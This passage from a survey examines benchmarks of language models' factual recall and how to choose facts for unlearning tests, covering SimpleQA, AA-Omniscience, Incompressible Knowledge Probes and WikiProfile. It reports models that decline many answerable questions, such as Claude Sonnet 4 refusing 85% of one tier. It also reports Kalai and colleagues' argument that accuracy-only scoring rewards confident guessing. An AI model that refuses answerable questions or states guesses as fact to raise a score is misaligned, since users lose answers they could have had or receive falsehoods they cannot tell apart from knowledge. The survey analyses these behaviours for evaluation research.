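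Instruction tuning can even lower the score. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, entered a competition where models had to list every correct object for a given subject and relation. Their pretrained model scored 0.68 by completing text, while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.57 through its chat interface. They attribute the drop to the tuned weights rather than the way of prompting. Their best set-up gave the pretrained model worked examples and kept only the answers that recurred across 64 to 256 attempts. This is a much better way to draw out a model's knowledge than the one the Monash study used with LLaMA-7B.

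Instruction tuning may still change the facts a model knows. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared pretrained and tuned versions of the same models and found that tuning hardly changed where they store knowledge. The tuned versions kept the original internal representations of that knowledge but also developed new ones. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) found that models memorise some of their own false answers during post-training, so tuning can also add falsehoods. A difference in score between two versions of a model may therefore reflect different facts, a different ability to answer in the test's format, or both.

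### When a score falls but the facts remain

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that a model's score fell sharply even though it lost almost none of the facts. They pretrained the model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original people dropped from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

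To see whether the facts were gone, they briefly retrained the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%, and to 96% when they repeated this at the end of the training on new people. Since the retraining included no answers about the people in the test, the model must have kept those facts. Accuracy had dropped mostly because the model lost the ability to apply them to the task.

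Sometimes the score recovers without any such help. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a model on two sets of invented biographies, then on new ones whose answers overlapped with those of only one set. The model's recall of the other set collapsed. Recall partly returned as training on the new biographies continued, even though the model never saw the old ones again. It later declined slowly. They traced the collapse to a shift in the internal states for all the old facts, which moved in the same direction, towards the new answers. The differences between those states survived, and subtracting the shift eliminated the collapse. The slow decline came from changes specific to individual facts, which do erase them.

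Unlearning also works by further training, so it can disrupt the model in the same ways. If the unlearned model's score falls on the forget set, a tester should check its answers to the same type of question about the retain set. A similar fall there suggests a general problem with answering. If the retain-set score doesn't fall, the model can still answer that type of question, but it may have learned to withhold or misstate only the facts in the forget set.

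### Incomplete graphs and the cost of asking

Luo and colleagues name three limits of their method. Knowledge graphs are incomplete, each question covers only a single triple, and it is unclear how to score a response that gives only some of a question's correct answers.

An incomplete graph can make a correct answer look wrong. If it lists Harvard but not Columbia among the places where Obama studied, a model that answers "Columbia" gets no credit, and a statement about Columbia that is labelled false is actually true. This problem matters more for the symptoms of a disease than for birthplaces, since each person has only one birthplace. ChatGPT's lower score on UMLS may therefore partly reflect gaps in the reference answers. The restriction to single triples matters more for judging unlearning than for counting known facts, since a model may be able to work out a removed fact from others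 that it kept. The fuzzy match can also give the same credit for naming one of five correct objects as for naming all five.

*KGLens* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2023) addresses some of these problems and the effort of covering a whole graph. The system, developed at Apple, asks for an open answer only if a subject has fewer than ten correct objects, and otherwise asks a yes-or-no question. It takes false options from objects that occur with the same relation elsewhere, which makes them more plausible than random ones, and checks them against all of Wikidata to avoid any that are true. GPT-4 grades the open answers. This makes it an LLM grader, a language model that judges whether an answer matches the reference. Such a grader can recognise "Honolulu, Hawaii" as correct where a word match might fail, but *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026)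 cites research in which LLM graders were biased or inconsistent. In a check of 300 KGLens questions, human judges agreed with 96% of GPT-4's grades.

KGLens saves money by concentrating on facts that the model seems likely to get wrong. For each fact, it keeps an estimate of the probability θ of a wrong answer in the form of a Beta distribution:

θ ~ Beta(α, β), starting from α = β = 1.

The average of this distribution is α/(α + β), which starts at 0.5 for every fact. A wrong answer adds one to α, and a right answer adds one to β. The average is therefore 3/4 after two wrong answers and 1/4 after two right ones. The system also adds the results to facts that are directly connected in the graph, on the assumption that a model that gets one fact about a country wrong is more likely to get others wrong.

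In each round, KGLens draws a random value of θ from each fact's distribution and tests the model on the facts with the highest values. Facts it has rarely tested have wide distributions, so they sometimes get high values and are tested too. This follows a standard technique called Thompson sampling, which balances likely failures against uncertain cases.

In a simulation on about 2,700 basketball facts, the method estimated the error rates of the hardest facts as accurately as four and a half passes through the whole graph, using 65% of the computation. Writing and grading the questions with GPT-4 cost about $20 for such a graph, compared with $45 for eight full passes. These figures exclude the cost of running the model under test, which is usually higher.

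KGLens's main score is the win rate, the share of examined facts that a model gets right more often than wrong. GPT-4 averaged 79.7% across three graphs about countries, basketball and films. On the yes-or-no basketball questions, GPT-3.5-turbo got 58.0%, slightly less than the much weaker Davinci-002, because it often declined to answer and refusals count as failures. The F1 score would have penalised GPT-3.5-turbo less.

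Asking only selected questions also makes the win rate a poor estimate of how much of a graph a model knows. Each run had 60 rounds of 64 questions, or 3,840 in all, and the country graph had 7,844 facts, so a run could test at most half of them directly. The method chose those facts partly because the model seemed likely to get them wrong. That is sensible for finding gaps in a model's knowledge, but a baseline for unlearning needs facts that the original model reliably gets right.

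## Short questions for frontier models: SimpleQA and its successors

OpenAI also looked for facts that models get wrong, but used human question writers instead of a knowledge graph. By 2024, the leading models had high and nearly the same scores on older sets such as TriviaQA. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short closed-book questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno).

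Each SimpleQA question needed a single answer that would not change over time. The rules excluded "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?", because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both correct, so the writer had to ask for the city or the company. A second person then answered each question without seeing the writer's answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched and the supporting sources came from at least two different websites.

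SimpleQA uses ChatGPT to grade each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the question of which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, "Wout Weghorst" is correct. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect, although the Monash study's fuzzy match would have accepted it. A response that suggests searching the internet counts as not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with only two of the grades.

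### Keeping the questions that models fail

SimpleQA's question writers saw how four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, answered each question, and had to replace any question that all four got right. Because this rule filtered out easy questions, a SimpleQA score, like KGLens's win rate, is a poor estimate of how many facts a model knows.

Suppose researchers draft 1,000 questions, and a model always gets 600 right, always gets 200 wrong, and gets the other 200 right half the time. It would score 70% on the whole draft. The researchers then give this model four attempts at each question and discard any question it gets right all four times. This removes the 600 easy questions and about 12 of the uncertain ones. The model will get about 94 of the remaining 388 right, or 24%, so its score drops by 46 points even though its knowledge hasn't changed.

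So GPT-4o's 38.2% on SimpleQA and BERT's 32.3% on LAMA don't show that the two models know similar shares of the world's facts. The selection could also be unfair to OpenAI's models, because their mistakes decided which questions stayed in. Wei and colleagues checked this by testing Anthropic's Claude models, which had no part in the selection. The best of them scored 28.9%, so the questions seem hard for models in general.

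Keeping questions because a model failed them can also raise the share of wrong reference answers. When the reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question is kept. If ten of the 1,000 drafts in the example had wrong reference answers and the model answered them correctly, all ten would remain, and their share would rise from 1% to 2.6%. The second person's independent answer was meant to catch these errors, but both people can rely on the same mistaken source.

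### Wrong labels and what they do to a score

To estimate how many faulty questions remained, Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of them. The grader marked 56 of these answers wrong. The grader was at fault in 15 cases and the third person in 13, which leaves 28 faulty questions, or about 3%. One, about when an exhibition displayed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, had two correct answers, 2014 and 2015. Another was about when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve, for which reputable sources gave different dates.

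If 3% of a test's 1,000 reference answers are wrong, a model that knows every fact scores 97%. If the test also subtracts wrong answers from right ones, that model scores 94% (970 − 30 = 940 points). These errors matter little for a model that knows half the facts, which loses only about 15 points out of 1,000, but they matter a great deal for models near the top. A model that really gets 1% of the facts wrong will appear to get about 4% wrong. A model that scores 99% must be repeating some of the test's mistakes, which it may have learned from the same sources or from a copy of the test.

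In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind and Google Research set out to remove such errors and several other problems. They cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions in steps, and after each step they measured Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score (the combination of precision and recall that the Monash study used).

| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
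| Keep one question per source document | 3,095 | 54.3% |
| Remove questions that closely resemble others | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Remove questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Resolve or remove conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| Accept a range of values for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
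| Remove the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6% |

The original SimpleQA had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, so a model could lose 2.7% of the marks for not knowing one narrow subject. Almost a third of the answers were dates. Resolving conflicts between sources raised Gemini's score by 2.5 points, because the model no longer lost marks on questions that had two defensible answers or a wrong reference answer.

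Accepting a range for numbers raised the score by another 1.9 points (about 20 answers) with the same model and questions. The original grader required a match to the last significant figure, so it had marked a model wrong for saying that Edinburgh Castle had 2,111,532 visitors in 2018 when the reference was 2,111,578. The new references allow a margin of about 5% for very large numbers and 1% for medium ones, and require an exact match for small counts. Haas and colleagues also changed the grader's instructions so that a response listing several candidates without choosing one counts as not attempted.

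These corrections made the test easier, and the last step made it harder again to leave developers room for improvement. Models' average scores are almost exactly the same on the old and new versions, partly because the designers chose how many easy questions to remove.

When they thinned out similar questions, Haas and colleagues also preferred to keep those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all failed. GPT-4o's F1 was 3.5 points lower on the new test, and the two Claude 4 models, successors to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dropped by 4.0 and 4.4 points. These were the only significant drops among the 13 models tested. The selection may have lowered these models' scores, although Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is closely related to Gemini 2.0 Flash, lost only 1.4 points.

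### Why the test has to exclude search

All of these scores come from models without tools. When Haas and colleagues allowed tools, performance on SimpleQA Verified was nearly perfect. A model with a search engine can read the answer on a web page, so its score depends on how well it searches and reads rather than on what its weights store. An unlearned model with search might therefore score as well as the original even if it had lost every fact on the test.

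OpenAI published SimpleQA's questions and answers, so a model trained after that may have learned the answers from the published test, even if it has no internet access while being tested. A tester who wants to rule this out needs unpublished questions.

### Accuracy and penalties for wrong answers

SimpleQA counts abstentions separately, but testers usually rank models by a single number, and the order depends on which number they choose. In the previous section's example, model A got 40 questions right, got 20 wrong and abstained on 40, while model B got 45 right and 55 wrong. B leads 45% to 40% on accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, but A leads 20 to −10 when wrong answers are subtracted from right ones.

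Wei and colleagues describe a more general version, in which a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer costs p points. A beats B here whenever p is more than 1/7. If a model has a probability q of being right, answering earns it on average

q − p(1 − q),

which is positive only if q is greater than p/(1 + p). With p = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With p = 9, it should answer only above 90%. With p = 0, which is plain accuracy, it should always answer, because even a 1% chance of a point is better than none.

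Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this last case helps to explain why models still hallucinate, or state falsehoods as facts. In their account, some errors arise in pretraining because a model can't distinguish every true statement from every false one. They persist because developers optimise models to do well on tests, and most tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so a model that guesses will outrank an equally knowledgeable but more honest one. Kalai and colleagues want the owners of the most influential benchmarks to change their scoring, because they doubt that more hallucination tests will help while accuracy dominates the main rankings. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument about incentives and adds that even WildBench, which rates replies to real users on a ten-point scale, may score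 "I don't know" below an answer with minor falsehoods.

The incentive can't be the whole explanation, since some models abstain often even on tests that give no credit for it. On SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 declined to answer 64.5% of the questions, while GPT-4.1 declined 0.7%. GPT-4.1 was about twice as accurate (39.8% compared with 19.2%), but subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones gives Claude Opus 4 a score of 3 and GPT-4.1 a score of −20. Anthropic evidently trained its model to abstain often, even though this lowers its accuracy ranking.

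The penalty also has no obvious value, and Wei and colleagues call the choice "somewhat arbitrary" and leave it to the user. A wrong drug dose can be far worse than no answer, whereas a wrong guess in a pub quiz does no harm. Whatever the penalty, a model can decide sensibly whether to answer only if it can estimate how likely it is to be right. Wei and colleagues found that models' stated confidence rose with their accuracy but was consistently too high. They also asked each question 100 times and checked how often the most frequent answer was right. For o1-preview, OpenAI's best model on the test, an answer that appeared in 70% of attempts was right roughly 70% of the time, so an answer's frequency was a better guide to its accuracy than the model's stated confidence.

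Penalties are also less suitable for measuring knowledge than reliability, because they encourage refusals, which leave a tester unsure what the model stores. Like F1, the right-minus-wrong score can mislead in an unlearning test. If model B lost everything it knew and refused every question, its score would rise from −10 to zero.

### AA-Omniscience and FACTS Parametric

The best-known test with a penalty comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues describe it in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The test's open questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, science, and the humanities and social sciences. The current version, 1.1, appeared in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it has 3,000 questions, which each model answers once, without tools.

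The main score is right minus wrong, as a percentage of all questions, and runs from −100 to 100. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the public leaderboard, also gives accuracy and a hallucination rate, defined as

incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. Model A's rate is 20/60, or 33%, and model B's is 100%. When the test launched, Grok 4 and GPT-5 (at its high reasoning setting) both had an accuracy of 39%, but Jackson and colleagues report hallucination rates of 64% for Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5. These rates correspond to main scores of about 0 and −10.

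A low hallucination rate is easy to misread on its own, because a model can get one by declining nearly every question. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards. Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its overall Intelligence Index, where accuracy contributes up to 10 points and one minus the hallucination rate contributes up to 5. A model that refused every question would get all 5 of those points, while model B would get only 4.5 points in total for its 45 right answers.

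*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) explains that the parametric part of Google DeepMind's FACTS suite starts with questions that reflect what many users want to know, whereas SimpleQA's question writers could ask about anything that stumped the models. The FACTS designers then kept the questions that models still found difficult, so its scores have the same selection problem as SimpleQA's. Each fact either never changes or is tied to a specific date, as in "Who was the US president in 1995?".

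Wikipedia must also support every answer. Developers routinely train on Wikipedia, so a wrong answer is more likely to mean that the model failed to learn or recall the fact than that the training data lacked it. SimpleQA doesn't have this requirement, but Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of its 4,326 questions.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The highest F1 scores on SimpleQA Verified in the 2025 paper were 55.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 52.3% for GPT-5, both with standard settings and no tools. AA-Omniscience has more recent scores. Those for November 2025 come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and the later ones come from Artificial Analysis. The labels in brackets are reasoning settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers.

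| Date | Version | Highest right minus wrong | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1 | Gemini 3 Pro, 13 | Gemini 3 Pro, about 53% |
| April 2026 | 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 | GPT-5.5 (xhigh), 57% |
| September 2026 | 1 | GPT-6 Astra (high), 44 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 67% |
| November 2026 | 1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (high), 54 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 68% |

In November 2025, only four of the 40 models tested scored above zero. The best score then rose by 31 points in ten months, from 13 for Gemini 3 Pro to 44 for GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 3 Pro must have got about 40% of the questions wrong, while GPT-6 Astra got about 63% right and 19% wrong. About 10 points of the gain came from more right answers and 21 from fewer wrong ones, so a ranking by accuracy alone would not have reflected two-thirds of it. The fall in wrong answers fits the argument of Kalai and colleagues that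 scoring shapes behaviour, but developers had other reasons to reduce false answers, such as complaints from customers.

Two models from autumn 2026 closely resemble A and B. Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon* reported that, on the old version of the test, Argon had 51% accuracy and a 15% hallucination rate, while GPT-6 Astra had 63% accuracy and a 51% hallucination rate. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* put Astra's hallucination rate at 54%. The other columns are calculated from these figures.

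| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or abstained | Right minus wrong | Right minus twice wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 51% | 7% | 42% | 44 | 36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 19% | 18% | 44 | 25 |

Astra leads by 12 points on accuracy, the two tie when a wrong answer loses one point, and Argon leads by 11 when the penalty is two. Argon may still match Astra in factual knowledge. Its accuracy could be lower because it declines questions it would have answered correctly, and only a test that made both models answer every question could settle this.

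On version 1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 (max) at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 (max) at 46. Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 got 68% right and 22% wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) took Carbon's score as a sign that even the best models are far from consistently reliable at recalling facts. But Carbon mostly declined the questions it couldn't answer correctly, so a score of 54 doesn't mean that it got 46% of the questions wrong. Since each model answers each question once, the choice of the 3,000 questions could shift Fable 5.1's score by about three points either way, so its two-point gap from Opus 5.5 may be due to chance.

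Scores on the two versions of AA-Omniscience are not comparable. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Argon's hallucination rate is 4% on the new version, compared with 15% at its launch. Models show little sign of having memorised the published questions. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average.

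The entries for Anthropic's models are also labeled "fallback". An older entry for Claude Fable 5 names Opus 4.8 as the fallback, which suggests that a second model answers when the first one's safeguards block a question. If so, some of the facts credited to one model may come from another model's weights. This hardly matters to customers, but an unlearning test would have to switch the fallback off.

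By late November 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz compared it with Claude Fable 5.2, another new model, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He notes that Fable 5.2, at its maximum setting, led Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. AA-Omniscience makes up only 15% of that index, so a model could take the lead through better coding or science scores without recalling more facts.

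## Obscure facts and total storage: Incompressible Knowledge Probes

SimpleQA's question writers found hard facts by trial and error, but a tester can also predict which facts a model will miss. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) searched pretraining data for documents that mention the entities in both a question and its answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, these would mention both Dante and Florence. Models did better on questions with more such documents. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the paper estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on them. *CoLoTa* (2025), a later set of questions about obscure entities, describes the 2022 paper's evidence as causal as well as correlational.

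Few testers can search a model's pretraining data, so some use a fact's popularity as a proxy for how often it appears there. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, built PopQA by turning Wikidata triples into questions and calculating a popularity score for each. Models were less reliable on the less popular facts. According to Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, larger models have raised average scores, but failures on rare knowledge persist.

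Li (2026), of the start-up Pine AI, built a test around this pattern in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. Li wanted to estimate how many weights a commercial model has from how far its knowledge extends into obscure facts.

### Seven tiers of obscurity

The test has 1,400 closed-book questions, 200 in each of seven tiers. Tier 1 includes the capital of Norway, tier 5 includes the founding year of Eliot, Maine (1810), and tier 7 includes where a minor river in northern Russia flows. Li calls such facts incompressible because a model can't derive them from other facts and must store each one.

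Six "landmark" models, from a Qwen model with half a billion weights up to Gemini 3.1 Pro, determine the tiers. A question belongs in tier 3 if the third landmark answers it correctly and the second does not, and in tier 7 if all six fail. A landmark's own scores are therefore misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro gets 94% on tier 6 and 11% on tier 7, largely because its answers determined which tier those questions went into. GPT-5.5, which is not a landmark, gets 67% and 20%.

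GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions. About 82% of its candidate questions were in tiers 1 and 2, even when Li asked for harder ones, and none of its questions in the final set is above tier 4. A model can't reliably write questions whose answers it doesn't know. But GPT-5 answers 80% of the tier 5 questions correctly, so it also seems to be bad at thinking of obscure facts that it knows.

Li therefore took the harder questions from outside sources, with 557 from Wikidata and 345 from publication records of computer scientists. The other 97 are mostly easier questions that Li wrote or reused from earlier versions. To keep models from guessing answers or misreading questions, Li excluded questions whose answers follow from a rule, and added details such as a country or a date where several entities share a name. Questions about a researcher ask for the person's field and for one paper, system,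 institution or co-author. The right field alone earns only half a mark, because a model could guess "computer architecture" for a researcher it knows nothing about.

Reference answers are also less reliable for obscure facts. Only a quarter of the Wikidata entries for company headquarters passed a check against the web, and the others often failed because the company had moved. Wikidata sometimes listed the bronze foundry as a sculpture's creator. When Li corrected some wrong reference answers in the hardest tier, those questions dropped to tier 5 because models had already been answering them correctly.

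### A famous subject can have obscure facts

The results also show why a subject's popularity is only a rough guide to whether models know a particular fact about it. Li grouped places and institutions by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover them, and calculated how often models got their names and founding years right.

| Wikipedia editions | Name correct | Year correct |
|---|---|---|
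| 1–5 | 29.9% | 25.9% |
| 6–15 | 61.4% | 53.3% |
| 16 or more | 72.8% | 47.3% |

The last group has only 39 questions, so its figures are less certain. According to Li, the gap grows because every text about a famous bridge names it, while few give its opening year. Models also know the founding years of journals better than the journals' fame would predict, and the founding years of towns worse. Li suggests that bibliographies repeat journals' names and dates, whereas a town's founding year may appear only in the history section of its Wikipedia page. Li did not count mentions in any training data, so these explanations are untested. They do suggest that a tester who wants common or rare facts should judge each fact separately, since a famous person's birthplace and mother's maiden name may differ greatly in how often they appear.

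### How many facts can fit

Li's argument about size starts from information theory, in which picking one of n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits of information. A founding year that could be any of 500 years therefore takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits.

There are two main estimates of how many bits a model can store per weight. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates 2 bits, based on models trained on controlled sets of fact triples. The limit stayed at 2 bits when the weights were rounded to 8 bits each, and the models could use the stored facts in other tasks.

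Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorisation of random text instead. They trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million weights, on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token then carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, and a string carries 704. Since random strings have no pattern to learn, a model can predict one better than chance only by memorising part of it:

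bits memorised = 704 + log₂ p,

where p is the probability that the model gives to the whole string. A model that has learned nothing gives it a probability of 2⁻⁷⁰⁴, so the result is zero. If training raises this to 2⁻¹⁰⁴, the model has memorised 600 bits. Added up over all the strings, the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight, and larger datasets did not raise it. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits increased the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

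The lower figure, 2 bits per weight, is for facts that a model can use, and the higher one, 3.6, is for the exact wording of meaningless strings. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights can store 14 billion bits. If each founding year takes 9 bits, that is at most about 1.6 billion founding years, or 2.8 billion at 3.6 bits per weight.

A real model will hold far fewer. Its weights also have to store grammar, reasoning skills and everything else it has learned. The 9 bits cover only the year, not the information needed to link it to the right institution. Morris and colleagues also trained their models on the same strings many times, while ordinary training text may mention a rare fact only once or twice.

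Li reverses the argument to infer a model's size from the facts it knows. A model that knows F facts of 9 bits each must have at least 9F/2 weights. But the test has only 1,400 questions, and even at 9 bits each, the answers would total 12,600 bits, which could fit in 6,300 weights. A high score therefore implies a large model only if the questions represent a vast number of equally obscure facts that the model also knows. The theory doesn't give this number, so Li estimates size by comparing scores with those of models whose size is public.

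### Estimating size from a score

In the current version of the test, a right answer earns one mark, and wrong answers and refusals earn nothing. A model's score is the average of its seven tier scores. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, the best-fitting line is

score = 24.2% + 15.9% × log₁₀ N,

where N is the number of weights in billions. The line predicts 37.6% for a model with 7 billion weights, which is exactly what Mistral 7B scores. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 points. The fit has an R² of 0.910, meaning that size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores.

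Li's filtering probably makes the fit look better than it would on a random set of obscure facts. Li dropped a question as probably ambiguous if a smaller landmark answered it correctly and a larger one failed, which removed about 15% of the candidates. Some of these may have been clear questions about facts that the smaller model happened to learn, and removing those strengthens the link between size and score.

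Even so, individual estimates are rough. The 90% band runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times it. GPT-5.5's score of 82.6% corresponds to 4.7 trillion weights, with a band from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. For models this large, the true uncertainty is wider than this band, because Li had only two models of known size at the top of the range when fitting the line.

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token. Their total number of weights predicted scores better than the number used per token (R² of 0.67 compared with 0.41), which suggests that facts are spread across all the weights. Part of this difference may be an artefact. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-checking incompressible knowledge probes*, re-examined the first version of the test and pointed out that most of the models use a similar number of weights per token, so that number can't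 easily explain much of the variation. When they used it instead of the total, the typical error in predicted size was only about 13% larger.

Li found no significant improvement over time. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33). On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, they rose by about 2 points a month. Newer models have become much better at reasoning for their size without clearly storing more facts. However, the interval includes gains of up to 4 points a year on Li's test, and newer models may know more than their scores suggest if they refuse more often.

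### Problems with the test

The first version, a single-author preprint from April 2026, estimated that GPT-5.5 had about 9.7 trillion weights. Its scoring subtracted a mark for each wrong answer. According to the paper, tier scores could go below zero, but Sturb and LawrenceC found that the code raised negative scores to zero. For example, a small model that got 5% of a tier right and 85% wrong should have scored −80% for that tier, but the code gave it zero. Raising small models' scores flattened the line and inflated the estimates for large models. Sturb and LawrenceC also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about researchers. After fixing both problems, they estimated about 1.5 trillion weights for GPT-5.5, though they did not trust that figure either.

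Li replied to Sturb and LawrenceC that an AI agent and Claude Code had generated the paper, code and data in about four days, and that nobody had reviewed them. Li also said that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version drops the penalty, removes 89 flawed questions and reports ranges instead of single numbers. The finding that scores hardly change over time held up in all of Sturb and LawrenceC's checks.

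Of the 600 questions in the hardest tiers, 5 to 7, 259 are about computer scientists, so a model trained on more computing websites could look larger than it is. After Li adjusted for citations, models also recognised researchers with distinctive names more often than those with common East Asian names (44.6% versus 22.6% of the time).

Claude Sonnet 4 scores 51.1%, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scores 72.6%. Sonnet 4 refuses 85% of the tier 5 questions, and 3.7 Sonnet refuses 15%. Li thinks refusals explain most of the gap in scores but notes that the older model's answers don't prove that the newer one has the same facts.

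Comparing the same model's scores with and without reasoning gives clearer evidence. Claude Opus 4.1 gets 25% on tier 5 when it answers directly and 71% when it reasons first. Reasoning does not change the weights, so at least part of the 46-point difference must come from facts the model had stored but did not give when answering directly. With reasoning, it may have refused less often or recalled more. Better recall would fit the evidence from Calderon and colleagues that models often store rare facts without recalling them directly.

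### Choosing facts with room to fall

Li's tier scores are useful for choosing facts for an unlearning test, even if the size estimates are wrong. The table gives the scores of four models.

| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | Tier 6 | Tier 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 30% | 15% | 8% | 9% | 17% | 8% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 96% | 51% | 26% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
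| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 99% | 84% | 71% | 30% | 10% | 6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 96% | 95% | 67% | 20% |

Suppose an unlearning method makes Llama 3.1 8B lose half of the facts it can recall in every tier. On 200 questions from tier 2, the model would go from 192 right answers to 96. On 200 from tier 5, it would go from six to three, which could easily be due to chance. A tester who used only tier 5 might conclude that the method had done nothing. Tier 5 would work well for GPT-5.5, since the same loss would take it from 190 right answers to 95.

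The retain set also needs to be chosen carefully. If it contains only well-known facts, such as the capital of Norway, the score may stay near 97% while the model loses many rarer facts that the developer wanted to keep. For Llama 3.1 8B, a tester could detect this damage using questions from tiers 3 and 4 that the model answered correctly before unlearning.

Low scores in the hard tiers may not reflect knowledge. Gemma 3 270M, the smallest model in the table, gets 12% on tier 7, twice the score of Llama 3.3 70B. It is very unlikely to have stored more obscure facts than a model about 260 times its size. Its score more likely comes from lucky guesses, since some tier 7 questions ask only which country a mountain is in, and naming just a researcher's field earns half a mark. If its score fell to zero after unlearning, the model might have stopped guessing without losing any facts.

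Testers can avoid much of this by choosing individual facts instead of whole tiers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *IKP*, a catalogue page for the test, provides each model's result on each question, so a tester can look up which facts a model got right. But Li asked each question only once. Some of the right answers were probably guesses, and the model might miss those questions on a second attempt even without any attempt at unlearning.

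## Facts stored but not recalled: WikiProfile

A wrong answer on any of these tests could mean that the model never stored the fact, or that it stored the fact but failed to recall it. Calderon and colleagues, at Google Research and the Technion, built WikiProfile to separate the two cases using only a model's answers, since outsiders can't inspect the weights of most leading models. It has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts. Some recreate the situation in which the model probably learned the fact, and the others don't give that help.

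### One fact, ten questions

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money. It comes from the opening of the band's Wikipedia page, where the band's name appears before Paterson's. Calderon and colleagues call the earlier name the subject and the later one the object. A direct question asks for the object, and a reverse question asks for the subject.

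| Task | What the model sees | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The Wikipedia text, cut off just before Paterson's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Contextual question | The same text, then a question about the bassist | Bobby Paterson |
| Direct, two wordings | Only a question about which bassist helped to form Love and Money | Bobby Paterson |
| Reverse, two wordings | Only a question about which band Paterson formed with the three others | Love and Money |
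| Multiple choice, four versions | Each direct and reverse question with four options | As above |

Each question has two wordings, one close to Wikipedia's and one more conversational. WikiProfile includes the contextual question because chat models often answer a question more readily than they continue a document. The wrong options are harder to rule out than the random ones in the Monash study. For the question about the bassist, they include James Grant and Stuart Kerr, who were also founding members of the band.

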